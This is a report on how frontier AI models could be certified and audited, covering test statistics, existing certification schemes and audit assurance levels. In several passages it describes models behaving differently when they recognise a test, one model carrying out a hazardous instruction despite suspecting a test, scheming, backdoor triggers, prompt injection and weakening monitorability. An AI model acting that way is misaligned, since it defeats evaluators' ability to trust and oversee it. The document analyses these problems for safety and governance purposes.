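Software doesn't wear out like a pump, so aviation relies on a strict development standard, DO-178C, which requires developers to trace critical code back to written requirements and test it against them. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) treats this as proof that regulators can set verifiable numerical limits for very complex systems. But the one-in-a-billion limit applies to a whole function, such as flight control. Following the standard doesn't produce a measured failure rate for the code, so even in aviation, confidence in software comes largely from knowing how people built it.

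Certification can still miss a fatal flaw, as it did with Boeing's 737 MAX. The FAA approved the plane in 2017, and by March 2019 two had crashed, killing 346 people. Regulators around the world then used their power to withdraw approval and grounded the plane, which probably prevented more crashes. The FAA didn't let it fly again until November 2020, after Boeing had changed the flight-control software.

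### Which product, and for what use?

An airliner's certificate covers the whole aircraft, but it is less clear what the whole product is for a frontier model. ChatGPT and Claude each combine a model's weights with a system prompt, safety filters and tools such as web search, and the developer can change any of these separately.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that a model's measured safety could differ by about 5–20 percentage points depending on the format of the test. It also tested six models inside scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work, for example by splitting up a task. Scaffolds that preserved the content of a request usually did little harm, but those that destroyed its structure could make models less safe, by amounts that varied widely between models. A certificate for a model on its own therefore wouldn't cover an agent that another company builds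 with it.

The uses are even harder to define. An aircraft's manual gives the speeds and altitudes at which pilots may fly it, but people ask the same chatbot for recipes, legal advice and computer code, and a few ask for help with crimes. Ziosi and colleagues report that most AI organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Some harms appear only after another company builds the model into a product, which may not have existed when the certifier tested the model.

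A certifier could approve a model for one use, such as summarising patients' records, much as medical-device regulators approve a device for a stated purpose. That would help hospitals, but it wouldn't cover the model's other uses, including the most dangerous ones.

An assessment may achieve very little if its scope is too narrow. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, by the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools. The law seems to have covered too little to change employers' behaviour much.

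Models also change much faster than aircraft. Aviation standards call for developers to complete and document one stage of work before the next, while AI developers train, test and adjust repeatedly. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes this mismatch as a recurring problem in using AI in aircraft. It also cites a review that found no single method of certifying machine learning was sufficient at every level of risk.

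Aviation rules separate major design changes from minor ones, which need less review. Nobody can reliably tell in advance which changes to a model are minor. In the owl experiment described earlier, removing a default system prompt was enough to hide a trait from testers.

A certificate could at least state what would make it invalid, such as new weights or a new tool. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which compares aviation's paperwork with documents that specify how AI systems should behave, found no such condition in any of the AI documents it examined.

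### How much risk is acceptable?

Many frontier developers have published safety frameworks with capability thresholds. For example, a developer might promise stronger safeguards once a model can help a non-expert make a biological weapon. But the threshold depends only on what the model can do. The risk also depends on how many people want such a weapon, what else stands in their way, and how well the safeguards work.

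Developers choose their own thresholds and respond differently when a model reaches them. In early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Meta's framework ruled out releasing a model with "high" risk, while OpenAI's required extra safeguards for a model with "high" capability. There was no established way to check, before release, a developer's decision that a model's risk was acceptable.

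Developers also rarely express acceptable risk as a number. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Amazon's framework 8% on how well it defined the company's risk tolerance. The paper recommended stating the maximum acceptable risk as a probability and a severity, such as the number of deaths.

Some companies instead assess how much risk a new model adds to what already exists. They use different baselines, such as their own previous model, competitors' models or the world before AI, so their results aren't comparable. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can also grow unnoticed. If a company let each new model be 10% riskier than the last, the tenth new model would be about 2.6 times as risky as the original.

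Agreeing on a number is hard partly because the worst harms have never happened, so nobody can estimate their probability from past accidents. It is also unclear what to count, because a conversation with a model can be anything from small talk to an all-day session in which the model controls a company's computers.

Even rare failures matter when so many people use AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more. If each user had one conversation a week, a failure rate of one in a million conversations would mean at least 700 failures a week. Whether people would accept that rate depends on the harm each failure could do. They might accept it for bad recipes, but not for working instructions for a weapon.

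A certifier would also have to combine its assessments of very different harms. Ziosi and colleagues note that nobody has settled whether one unacceptable risk should be enough to fail a whole model, or how to weigh discrimination against cyberattacks.

Where to set the pass mark is partly a choice about what people should have to tolerate, so better science would not settle it. In the UK's nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Regulators had to choose those figures, and regulators could choose figures for AI before anyone knows how to measure whether a model meets them.

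### What three million clean trials would prove

If a regulator allowed no more than one dangerous answer per million conversations, a tester could try to show that a model met this limit by running many conversations and finding no dangerous answers.

As with spot checks on a dataset, if the model fails with probability *p* in each trial, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

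(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. To rule out a rate above one in a million, the tester needs about three million trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the tester needs about 4.7 million trials in total.

A large company could afford to run three million short conversations, but grading them is harder. A person spending one minute on each would need about 25 years of full-time work. Software is faster, but its errors matter at this scale. A grader that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would produce 300 false alarms, and a grader that missed half of all dangerous answers would double the number of trials needed.

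The same method would take three billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years, to verify aviation's limit of one failure per billion hours. Aircraft engineers avoid this by calculating the risk from the failure rates of the parts and how the parts are connected. Nobody can yet do the equivalent for a frontier model, because its behaviour doesn't come from separate components with known failure rates.

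#### When use differs from the test

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials are independent random samples of how people will use the model. A thousand rewordings of one question aren't a thousand independent trials, because a model that handles one safely will probably handle the rest safely.

The mix of requests matters even more. Suppose a model always gives a dangerous answer to questions about one rare drug interaction. These questions make up one in ten million of the test conversations, so the model has about a 74% chance of getting through three million trials without a failure. If a hospital then adopts the model and one in a thousand of its staff's questions is about that interaction, the model will fail on 0.1% of their questions, a thousand times the limit it seemed to meet in testing.

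Attackers don't choose their requests at random either; they keep trying until something works, then share it. A prompt that defeats the safeguards might never come up in three million ordinary conversations, yet work almost every time once someone has posted it online. The same is true of the trigger phrase for a backdoor planted in the training data.

### Do safety tests measure safety?

Random sampling wouldn't help if the tests were poor. Evaluations can underestimate a model if testers give it less computing power, fewer attempts or worse tools than its users will have. Ziosi and colleagues add that small changes in wording can alter the results, and that few evaluations study representative groups of people using the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also questions whether red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, gives reproducible results.

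Another problem, which aviation doesn't have, is that frontier models can often recognise when they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure this ability and to find which safety tests are easiest to recognise. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, three million trials without a failure may only show how it behaves in tests.

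Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *SayDo* (2026) gave models hazardous tasks, some of which involved controlling a simulated robot. One open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test, compared with 39% of the others. This doesn't prove that recognising the test made the model more careful, because an obviously dangerous task might cause both suspicion and caution. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was probably in a test and that refusing might be the right answer, then carried out the hazardous instruction anyway.

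Experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested are better evidence, but their results also conflict. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), one group found that the size and direction of the effect on safety varied by model. Another found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. A certifier therefore can't assume that every test result is too optimistic and subtract a standard amount.

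*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) argues that once a model's behaviour is known to depend on the test setting, claims about its safety have to be narrower. A certifier could truthfully report that a model refused certain requests under certain test conditions. To claim that it would also refuse them in ordinary use, the certifier would need separate evidence that the model behaves the same way there.

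### Surveillance and withdrawal

Real use could supply some of that evidence, since people hold millions of conversations with AI models every day, but only if someone notices the failures. Ziosi and colleagues find that data on where and how people use models is limited, and that the public databases of AI incidents depend on voluntary reports. Failures can also be harder to notice than an air crash, because someone who follows bad medical advice from a chatbot may never connect it with a later illness.

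Surveillance is also harder with AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Developers often use a second model to monitor an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. The UK AI Security Institute's tests suggest that such monitoring is becoming more difficult. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make frontier models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

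Regulators have only partial power to withdraw a model. The EU can restrict the sale of a general-purpose model, but it has no safety certificate to revoke. If a developer has published a model's weights, no regulator can recall all the copies. Companies also often use their most advanced models internally before releasing them, so a certificate required only for release would not cover harm from that earlier use.

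Competent assessors exist too, although only a few well-resourced organisations can examine frontier models rigorously. A later section covers the separate problem of their independence. A competent assessor still needs a valid test and a pass mark.

### Safety cases

In some industries, the company has to argue that its system is safe, and the regulator looks for flaws in the argument. The company's document, called a safety case, combines a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the UK's nuclear industry in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to them in their safety frameworks.

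Here is how a simple safety case might support the claim that a model won't meaningfully help anyone make a biological weapon:

1. The developer removed most of the dangerous material before training. The evidence is the filter's rules, its measured error rate and an auditor's check of the data.
2. The model can't easily relearn the material. The evidence is a series of attempts to retrain it.
3. Filters and monitoring would stop most of the remaining dangerous requests. The evidence is the results of attacks by outside experts.
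4. The remaining risk is acceptable. A named executive takes responsibility for that decision and explains it.

Besides test scores, a safety case can use evidence about how developers built the system, as aviation does for software. A reviewer can also challenge a particular step, for example by asking whether synthetic data went through the same filter.

Feakins and colleagues support safety cases but think AI researchers have adopted the term without enough of the method. In other industries, engineers start a safety case early in development and update it until they retire the system. Most proposals for frontier AI instead focus on whether to release a finished model. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aerospace, where a system's safety comes from engineering decisions throughout its development rather than from test flights without crashes.

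A safety case can also become what engineers call "paper safety", a document that people write to justify a decision they have already made. A company with a release date has a strong incentive to collect evidence that supports release and to stop looking for evidence against it. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that safety cases worsen people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that preparing a proper safety case involves gathering evidence about risks throughout development. This would help only if a reviewer can reject the safety case.

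Engineers designed safety cases for mature systems whose hazards they could list. A frontier model's dangers are numerous and hard to define, so an argument that covers every listed hazard may still miss an important one. Ziosi and colleagues worry that such an argument could create a false sense of safety, so they leave open whether safety cases suit frontier AI at all.

The evidence in a safety case can also be weaker than it looks. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research that reduced scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, from over 10% to under 1%. *The Evaluation Differential* notes that the same training made the models more aware of their situation, so part of the improvement may have come from the models recognising the tests. A well-written safety case that used this result as strong evidence that the risk is now small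 would state the assumption that the model behaves the same way outside tests, so that a reviewer could challenge it.

A safety case still needs a pass mark, because somebody has to decide what "acceptably safe" means. UK safety regulation often requires companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing them until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. That works reasonably well when engineers agree on what is practicable. But a company developing frontier models could call almost any expensive precaution impracticable, especially if its competitors don't take it.

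### Is it too early to certify?

One could argue that certification should wait because so many parts are missing. A regulator that acts now might approve models using tests that turn out to be worthless. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work. Companies that have spent millions on passing a test will probably want to keep it, and a certificate could give them a defence when something goes wrong. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly built system could do more to protect AI companies than people.

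Other industries began formal safety assessment before their science was complete. The US began certifying aircraft designs in 1927, long before jet airliners existed. The UK's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, ten years before US regulators published the first full-scale estimate of the probability of reactor accidents. Waiting also has a downside, since developers release new models whether or not anyone can certify them. Requiring evidence would give companies a reason to pay for better tests.

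Both sides could cite the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner. It had a British certificate when two of the planes broke up in flight in early 1954, killing everyone on board. The government withdrew the certificate, and investigators found the cause by repeatedly pressurising a Comet in a tank of water until the cabin burst from metal fatigue. The certificate had given passengers false confidence because engineers didn't understand the danger well enough. But the authorities could ground the planes and investigate, and manufacturers built safer aircraft as a result.

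Early aviation engineers could learn from crashes because they were visible and each killed a limited number of people. Some AI failures may go unnoticed, and a few could be too destructive to learn from in this way. The Comet also stayed the same while engineers studied it, whereas a developer may replace an AI model before anyone finishes testing it. So aviation history is a good argument against waiting for complete science, but a weaker argument that certificates would make frontier models safe in the meantime.

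The history suggests starting with the parts that let a regulator discover and correct its mistakes, especially mandatory incident reports and the power to withdraw a model. Regulators could require these now, along with a record of which version and tools an assessor tested. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* similarly concludes that documents about AI systems could already meet aviation's standards, even though aviation's methods fail for the systems as a whole.

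An early certificate could state that a specific version of a model, with specific tools and instructions, passed certain tests on a given date. The result would expire if the model, tools, instructions or tests changed. A hospital or a regulator could use that information. The certificate shouldn't describe the model as safe until someone has set a limit on acceptable risk and found a credible way to check that the model meets it.

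## AI certificates that already exist

Nobody yet issues a dated, version-specific certificate like this for a frontier model. Today's certificates cover either how a company manages its AI or how a particular product built on a model behaves. From December 2027, EU law will also require an assessment of AI systems with sensitive uses.

### ISO/IEC 42001 certifies the organisation

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for managing AI. According to CEPA, it requires companies to assign responsibility, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. An annex lists 38 controls, and a company must justify leaving any of them out. One is a process for recording the provenance of data.

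Private certification bodies carry out the audits, usually in two stages. The auditors first read the company's policies and risk assessments, agree on the scope of the certificate and decide whether the company is ready for the second stage. They then interview staff and sample records to see whether people follow the policies. For example, they might pick a recent model release and ask who approved it and on what evidence. The company must fix any serious gap before it gets a certificate, and someone outside the audit team decides whether to grant it. The certificate lasts three years, with a smaller audit at least once a year.

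A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets rules for the certifiers. India's national accreditor, NABCB, has added these rules to its general checklist for certifiers. The *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026) requires the certifier to identify which of its documents meets each requirement, and NABCB's assessors review the answers.

The UK's national accreditation body, UKAS, gave its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 to BSI, the British standards organisation. BSI (2025) announced this on 17 November, along with an accreditation from the Dutch equivalent of UKAS. CEPA dates the UKAS accreditation to January 2026, and BMTA's *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026) reported it on 27 January. Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026) reports that a second British certifier had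 also received UKAS accreditation by March.

AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM hold certificates, though some cover only part of the company's AI business. Amazon's first, in 2024, covered four cloud services, including Bedrock, which gives customers access to models from Anthropic and other developers. That certificate applied to how Amazon managed the service, not to how Anthropic had trained its models. Microsoft has a certificate that covers Microsoft 365 Copilot, and IBM has one for the management system behind its Granite models.

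#### Why a certified company can still release an unsafe model

A management audit can establish less than UKAS suggests when it describes the standard as "ensuring that systems are safe, transparent" and in line with good practice.

Suppose a developer decides to release any model that complies with no more than 2% of dangerous requests. It tests a new model, gets 1.8%, records the result and has an executive sign the release. An auditor could find nothing wrong with this process, because ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum rate and doesn't require the auditor to repeat the test. If the test was too easy, the real rate could be much higher than 1.8%.

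Likewise, an auditor can check that the company has a process for recording where its training data came from, and may look at some of the records, but doesn't search the data for pirated books or planted documents.

Another problem is that the auditor doesn't have to examine each model before its release, and a frontier developer may release a dozen in the three years that a certificate lasts.

The standard still has some value. A company that records who approved a release, and why, will be easier to investigate if the model later causes harm. Many business customers also want evidence that an outsider has looked at how the company manages AI, and a certificate provides it.

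### AIUC-1 certifies an AI agent

A company that sells an AI agent can have the agent itself tested. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed start-up, launched a certification scheme for this, called AIUC-1, in 2025. According to Lenny Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the scheme has more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. The controls cover risks that older certificates miss, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads.

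An outside auditor collects evidence and writes a report, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. The audit is done every year and the technical tests every quarter. The compliance firm Schellman became the first authorised auditor on 3 February 2026 (Schellman, 2026). The accounting firm KPMG has had one of its agents certified. It lists the coding-tool maker Cursor and the legal-software maker Harvey among the other certificate holders.

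Quarterly testing suits fast-changing products better than a three-year certificate, but if a company replaces the model inside its agent the day after a test, up to three months could pass before AIUC tests the new version. The certificate reflects only the annual audit, so Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results.

Buyers also need to check what the certificate covers, because AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent" and so leaves the seller to choose which agent to submit, with which tools and data. Zeltser also warns that a company can meet some of the safety and society requirements with documents alone. The scheme is unlikely to reveal much about the underlying model's training data, because a company that builds an agent on someone else's model usually doesn't have that data.

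#### The insurer's incentives

AIUC wrote the rules, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. These jobs are much more separate under ISO/IEC 42001. Zeltser compares AIUC's position to that of the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave many of them inflated ratings.

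AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, because AIUC loses money if a certified agent causes damage it has insured. This is a fair point, since a rating agency didn't have to pay when a bond it had rated highly defaulted. But an insurer can also charge more for a risky agent, and it loses nothing from harm the policy doesn't cover.

By early November 2026, AIUC had begun a joint offering with the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. It combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an accountant's report on how a service company protects its customers' data. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026), whose firm sells these audits, calls this a promising step. She adds that even with better methods, an assessment is credible only if the assessors are competent and independent. The AICPA brings decades of experience with audit standards, but a joint offering doesn't by itself separate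 the company that tests the agents from the company that insures them.

### The EU's assessment of high-risk systems

Under the EU AI Act, high-risk AI systems will have to pass an assessment before they can be sold. The Act classes a system as high-risk because of its use, for example in hiring, or because it is a safety component of a regulated product such as a medical device. The maker has to show that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

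In many cases, the maker assesses its own system. The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out the rules for stand-alone systems, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has the amended rule for products:

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as identifying people at a distance or recognising emotions | The maker, if it has fully applied the official technical standards or equivalent EU specifications; otherwise an outside body |
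| Critical infrastructure, education, hiring, credit, law enforcement, migration and courts | The maker |
| Safety components of products that have their own EU safety laws | Whoever the law for that product requires |

Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied all the relevant technical standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer must also have applied standards or EU specifications that cover all the EU AI Act's requirements for the AI to use this option.

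#### What self-assessment involves

A company that makes software for ranking job applicants falls into the second row of the table. It checks its own quality management system, the procedures it uses to design, test and monitor the software. It then compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements and checks that it developed the software as the documentation describes. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces these steps.

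No outsider has to see the training data or test the software before it goes on sale. The authorities can inspect it later and fine the company, but by then the software may have rejected thousands of applicants. The Commission can extend outside assessment to these uses if self-assessment works badly, after considering whether there are enough qualified assessors.

#### What an outside assessor can do

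The Act calls an outside assessor a notified body because a national authority designates it and notifies the Commission. A maker can usually choose which body to use, but a public authority assesses biometric systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities.

A notified body under the European Commission's *Annex VII* has much broader powers than an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor. It can have full access to the training, validation and test data where this is relevant and necessary for its work. If it isn't satisfied with the maker's tests, it has to run its own. It can also ask for access to the trained model, including its parameters, but only after every other reasonable way of checking has proved insufficient.

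If the system fails, the notified body has to refuse a certificate and explain why. If the problem is the training data, the maker has to retrain the system before applying again. None of the other schemes described here links data to certification so directly.

A certificate lasts up to four years for a stand-alone system and up to five for a product. The maker must report any change that could affect the system's compliance, and a substantial change requires a new assessment. If a system keeps learning after its release, changes the maker planned and documented in advance don't count as substantial.

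The notified body also carries out periodic audits, but Annex VII doesn't explicitly require surprise visits. The case of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French manufacturer of breast implants, shows why those could matter. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had approved the company's quality system and inspected it repeatedly, with advance notice. In 2010 French regulators found that the company had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone. The EU's Court of Justice later ruled that, under the law at the time, notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise inspections or test implants. They had to act only once they had evidence that something might be wrong.

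#### Unfinished standards and later deadlines

The Act's requirements are broad, so companies rely on technical standards for the details. If a company follows a harmonised standard, which is a European standard that the Commission has formally recognised, it is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law.

The first one, EN 18286, covers only the quality management system, which again concerns how a company organises its work. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, therefore exaggerates when it says the standard "changes everything". Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its recognition to 14 October. Standards on subjects such as risk management, logging and cybersecurity are meant to follow.

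An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't replace EN 18286. BSI's *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026) notes, for example, that the Act requires a strategy for legal compliance, including conformity assessment, which ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't provide. CEPA expects many companies to adopt both standards and warns that small ones may struggle to pay for consultants and auditors.

A maker of a biometric system can assess it without an outside assessor only if standards or official specifications exist for the requirements on the system itself. EN 18286 doesn't cover those requirements, so if the rules applied today, the maker would seemingly need an outside assessor. Finishing the missing standards will make compliance clearer, but will also let more makers avoid outside assessment.

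That gives the people who write the standards a lot of influence. On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness about how they work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The lack of standards was also the main reason the EU postponed the rules for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The rules for AI in regulated products now apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

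#### Why general-purpose models fall outside

The EU requires a conformity assessment for systems with particular uses. A general-purpose model has no single use, so the Act covers these models in a separate chapter. Besides the documentation and training-data summaries described earlier, it requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. The AI Office can investigate whether providers comply, but no outside body has to approve a model before its release.

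A company that builds job-ranking software on GPT-6 Astra has to assess the software. Hiring is a self-assessment category, so no outsider has to examine the software or the model.

The Act requires the company to agree in writing with OpenAI on the information and technical access it needs to comply, but this requirement doesn't clearly entitle the company to see the model's training data. A notified body assessing a biometric system could face the same difficulty if the system was built on another company's model.

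The 2026 amendment connects the two sets of rules only when a developer builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model and the system needs an outside assessment. The AI Office is then responsible for the assessment and assigns it to a notified body. This will mainly affect biometrics, because the rule excludes most regulated products. The certificate would cover only that system, not other uses of the model.

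### China and Singapore

China requires approval for many chatbots before their release. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion have had to complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Hundreds of services have done so. The company can assess itself or hire someone else to do it. The regulator reviews the result and can also demand information about the sources, size and types of the training data and how people labelled it.

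Technical requirements published in 2024 set numerical pass marks. People had to check at least 4,000 randomly chosen pieces of training data, and at least 96% had to be acceptable. In a test of at least 1,000 answers from the model, 90% had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it shouldn't answer. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

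China therefore has both a check of training data and a pass mark, which the voluntary certificates lack. But a 96% pass mark allows up to 160 unacceptable pieces among the 4,000, and a sample that small would almost certainly miss 250 planted documents. The meaning of "acceptable" is also strongly political. The first category of prohibited content is anything that violates "core socialist values", so a model could fail for criticising the government. Registration shows that a service met the state's content rules, but it doesn't show that the service can't help someone build a weapon.

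CEPA notes that Singapore prefers voluntary governance and testing. The government introduced AI Verify in 2022 as a set of software tests and a checklist based on 11 principles, including fairness, safety and transparency. A company can run the tests on its own computers and share the report with customers. The tests have no pass mark, and the government doesn't guarantee that a tested system is safe. The original software tested conventional models, such as those that predict whether a borrower will repay a loan. Project Moonshot, a separate toolkit for language models, followed in 2024.

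### The schemes side by side

| Scheme | What it examines | Who tests or assesses | Are training data examined? | How long it lasts | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's processes | A private certification body, usually accredited | The process for managing data, with perhaps a sample of records | Three years, with annual checks | No certificate, but the company can keep selling |
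| AIUC-1 | An agent and the controls around it | AIUC tests the agent; an auditor checks the evidence | Probably not those of the underlying model | One year, with quarterly tests | No certificate, but the company can keep selling |
| EU self-assessment | A high-risk system and its maker's processes | The maker | By the maker | Until a substantial change | The maker may not sell the system until it complies |
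| EU outside assessment | A high-risk system and its maker's processes | A notified body or public authority | Yes, where necessary | Up to four or five years | No certificate and no sale; retraining if the data are at fault |
| China's registration | A public generative AI service | The company or a hired assessor, then the regulator | A sample, plus information on sources | No fixed term | The company may not offer the service to the public |
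| AI Verify | An AI system and the processes around it | Usually the company | Through questions about how the company manages data | No certificate to expire | Nothing, since there is no pass mark |

The two EU rows describe rules that don't apply yet.

### Do certificates make products safer?

Nobody seems to have shown that holders of ISO/IEC 42001 or AIUC-1 certificates have fewer serious AI incidents than other companies. It would be hard to find out, because both schemes are young, companies rarely have to report incidents, and careful companies may be more likely to apply for a certificate.

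Older certificates have a mixed record. The British government promotes Cyber Essentials, a basic security certificate, by saying that organisations using its controls make 92% fewer cyber-insurance claims. Some of that difference is probably due to which organisations choose to take part. But the certificate requires specific controls that are known to work, such as installing security updates quickly, so it may well have prevented some attacks.

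Passing an audit can guarantee little. In September 2013, assessors certified that the American retailer Target met the payment card industry's security standard. About two months later, thieves began stealing the details of some 40 million of its customers' cards.

A certificate can even attract untrustworthy companies. In the 2000s, the economist Benjamin Edelman found that websites with a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as websites without it. Dubious websites had the most to gain from looking respectable, and TRUSTe's checks weren't strict enough to keep them out. Edelman didn't find this problem with a seal from the Better Business Bureau, which was choosier about its members.

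If AIUC published how many agents fail its tests, buyers could judge how strict it is. Because AIUC is also an insurer, it learns when a certified agent causes a loss it covers. Publishing those claims would provide some of the first evidence on whether certified agents are any safer.

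## Independent audits of frontier developers

None of these certificates covers everything a frontier developer does. A developer may use models it never releases or store a model's weights insecurely, and a test of one product would miss both. A few outside groups have begun to examine developers more broadly. One of the most active is METR, an American nonprofit that tests what AI models can do and reviews developers' claims about risk.

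The most detailed plan for such audits is *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors published in January 2026. Some of them work for organisations that would carry out audits or profit from them, including METR, Apollo Research and AIUC, so they have an interest in greater demand for audits. They also know better than most people what developers let outsiders see.

### How an audit works

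The auditor and the developer first agree on the scope. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, theft or sabotage of models and data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. For each of these, the auditor checks whether the company's claims are true, then compares the company's practices with its own policies, the law and good industry practice.

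An audit with a narrow scope can be accurate but misleading. The auditor might correctly find that a public chatbot has strong safeguards without examining a more capable version, with weaker safeguards, that the company's staff use. Or the company might protect its public service well but its model weights badly, so a thief could run the model with no safeguards. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to judge the company as a whole.

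An auditor with black-box access can only send the model requests and read its answers, much as a customer does. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as its written reasoning. White-box access includes the weights and the training data. The auditor may also want incident reports, records of who approved each release, and a version of the model without safeguards, to learn what it could do if the safeguards failed.

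Developers worry about leaks, so auditors can work at the company's offices or on its computers. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have also tried software that lets a developer and an evaluator each keep their material hidden from the other, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

The auditor then runs its own tests, attacks the safeguards, repeats some of the company's evaluations and interviews staff about whether they follow the written procedures. The developer shouldn't keep the auditor's test questions, because it could train on them. The auditor should also check that the model it tested is the one customers are using. All this depends on the tests being valid, and test validity is as much a problem for audits as for certificates.

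Before the report is final, the company can correct factual errors and supply evidence that the auditor missed. The report gives the audit's scope, its conclusions and the reasons for them, how much confidence readers should have in those conclusions, and what the company should fix. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full version to the company's board and publishing a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair.

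An audit's conclusions would also expire when the facts behind them change. An auditor might examine a company's management once or twice a year, do extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident, and use software to track day-to-day changes in a model's settings.

METR's work with Anthropic in early 2026 shows how an auditor can follow up on a review. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's 11 February report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic revised the report, and METR reviewed the new version, with access to an unredacted copy, in *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR found the evidence generally clear but thought more analysis would help in places. METR (2026) also published a review and an updated review of Anthropic's claims about AI that automates research, and it expected Anthropic to change the public report accordingly.

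### Four levels of assurance

An auditor who queries a model for three weeks can't be as confident as one who spends years inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell such audits apart:

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could detect | What the auditor could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions of a model, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Undisclosed models; staff who ignore the written policy; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
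| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months; grey-box access, detailed safety documents, records of decisions, interviews across the company | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; policies that staff don't follow | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 (high) | Years; white-box access and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring or collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
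| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; several independent teams, unannounced inspections, physical tests of the hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

The cost estimates are very uncertain. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-2 would be possible by mid-2026, but AAL-3 no earlier than 2027 and AAL-4 no earlier than late 2027, even with heavy investment.

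They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI because it matches the best current practice, so developers could start immediately. They concede that some other industries wouldn't call it an audit, since the auditor takes much of what the company says on trust. An outside auditor running its own tests may still find a dangerous ability that the developer overlooked.

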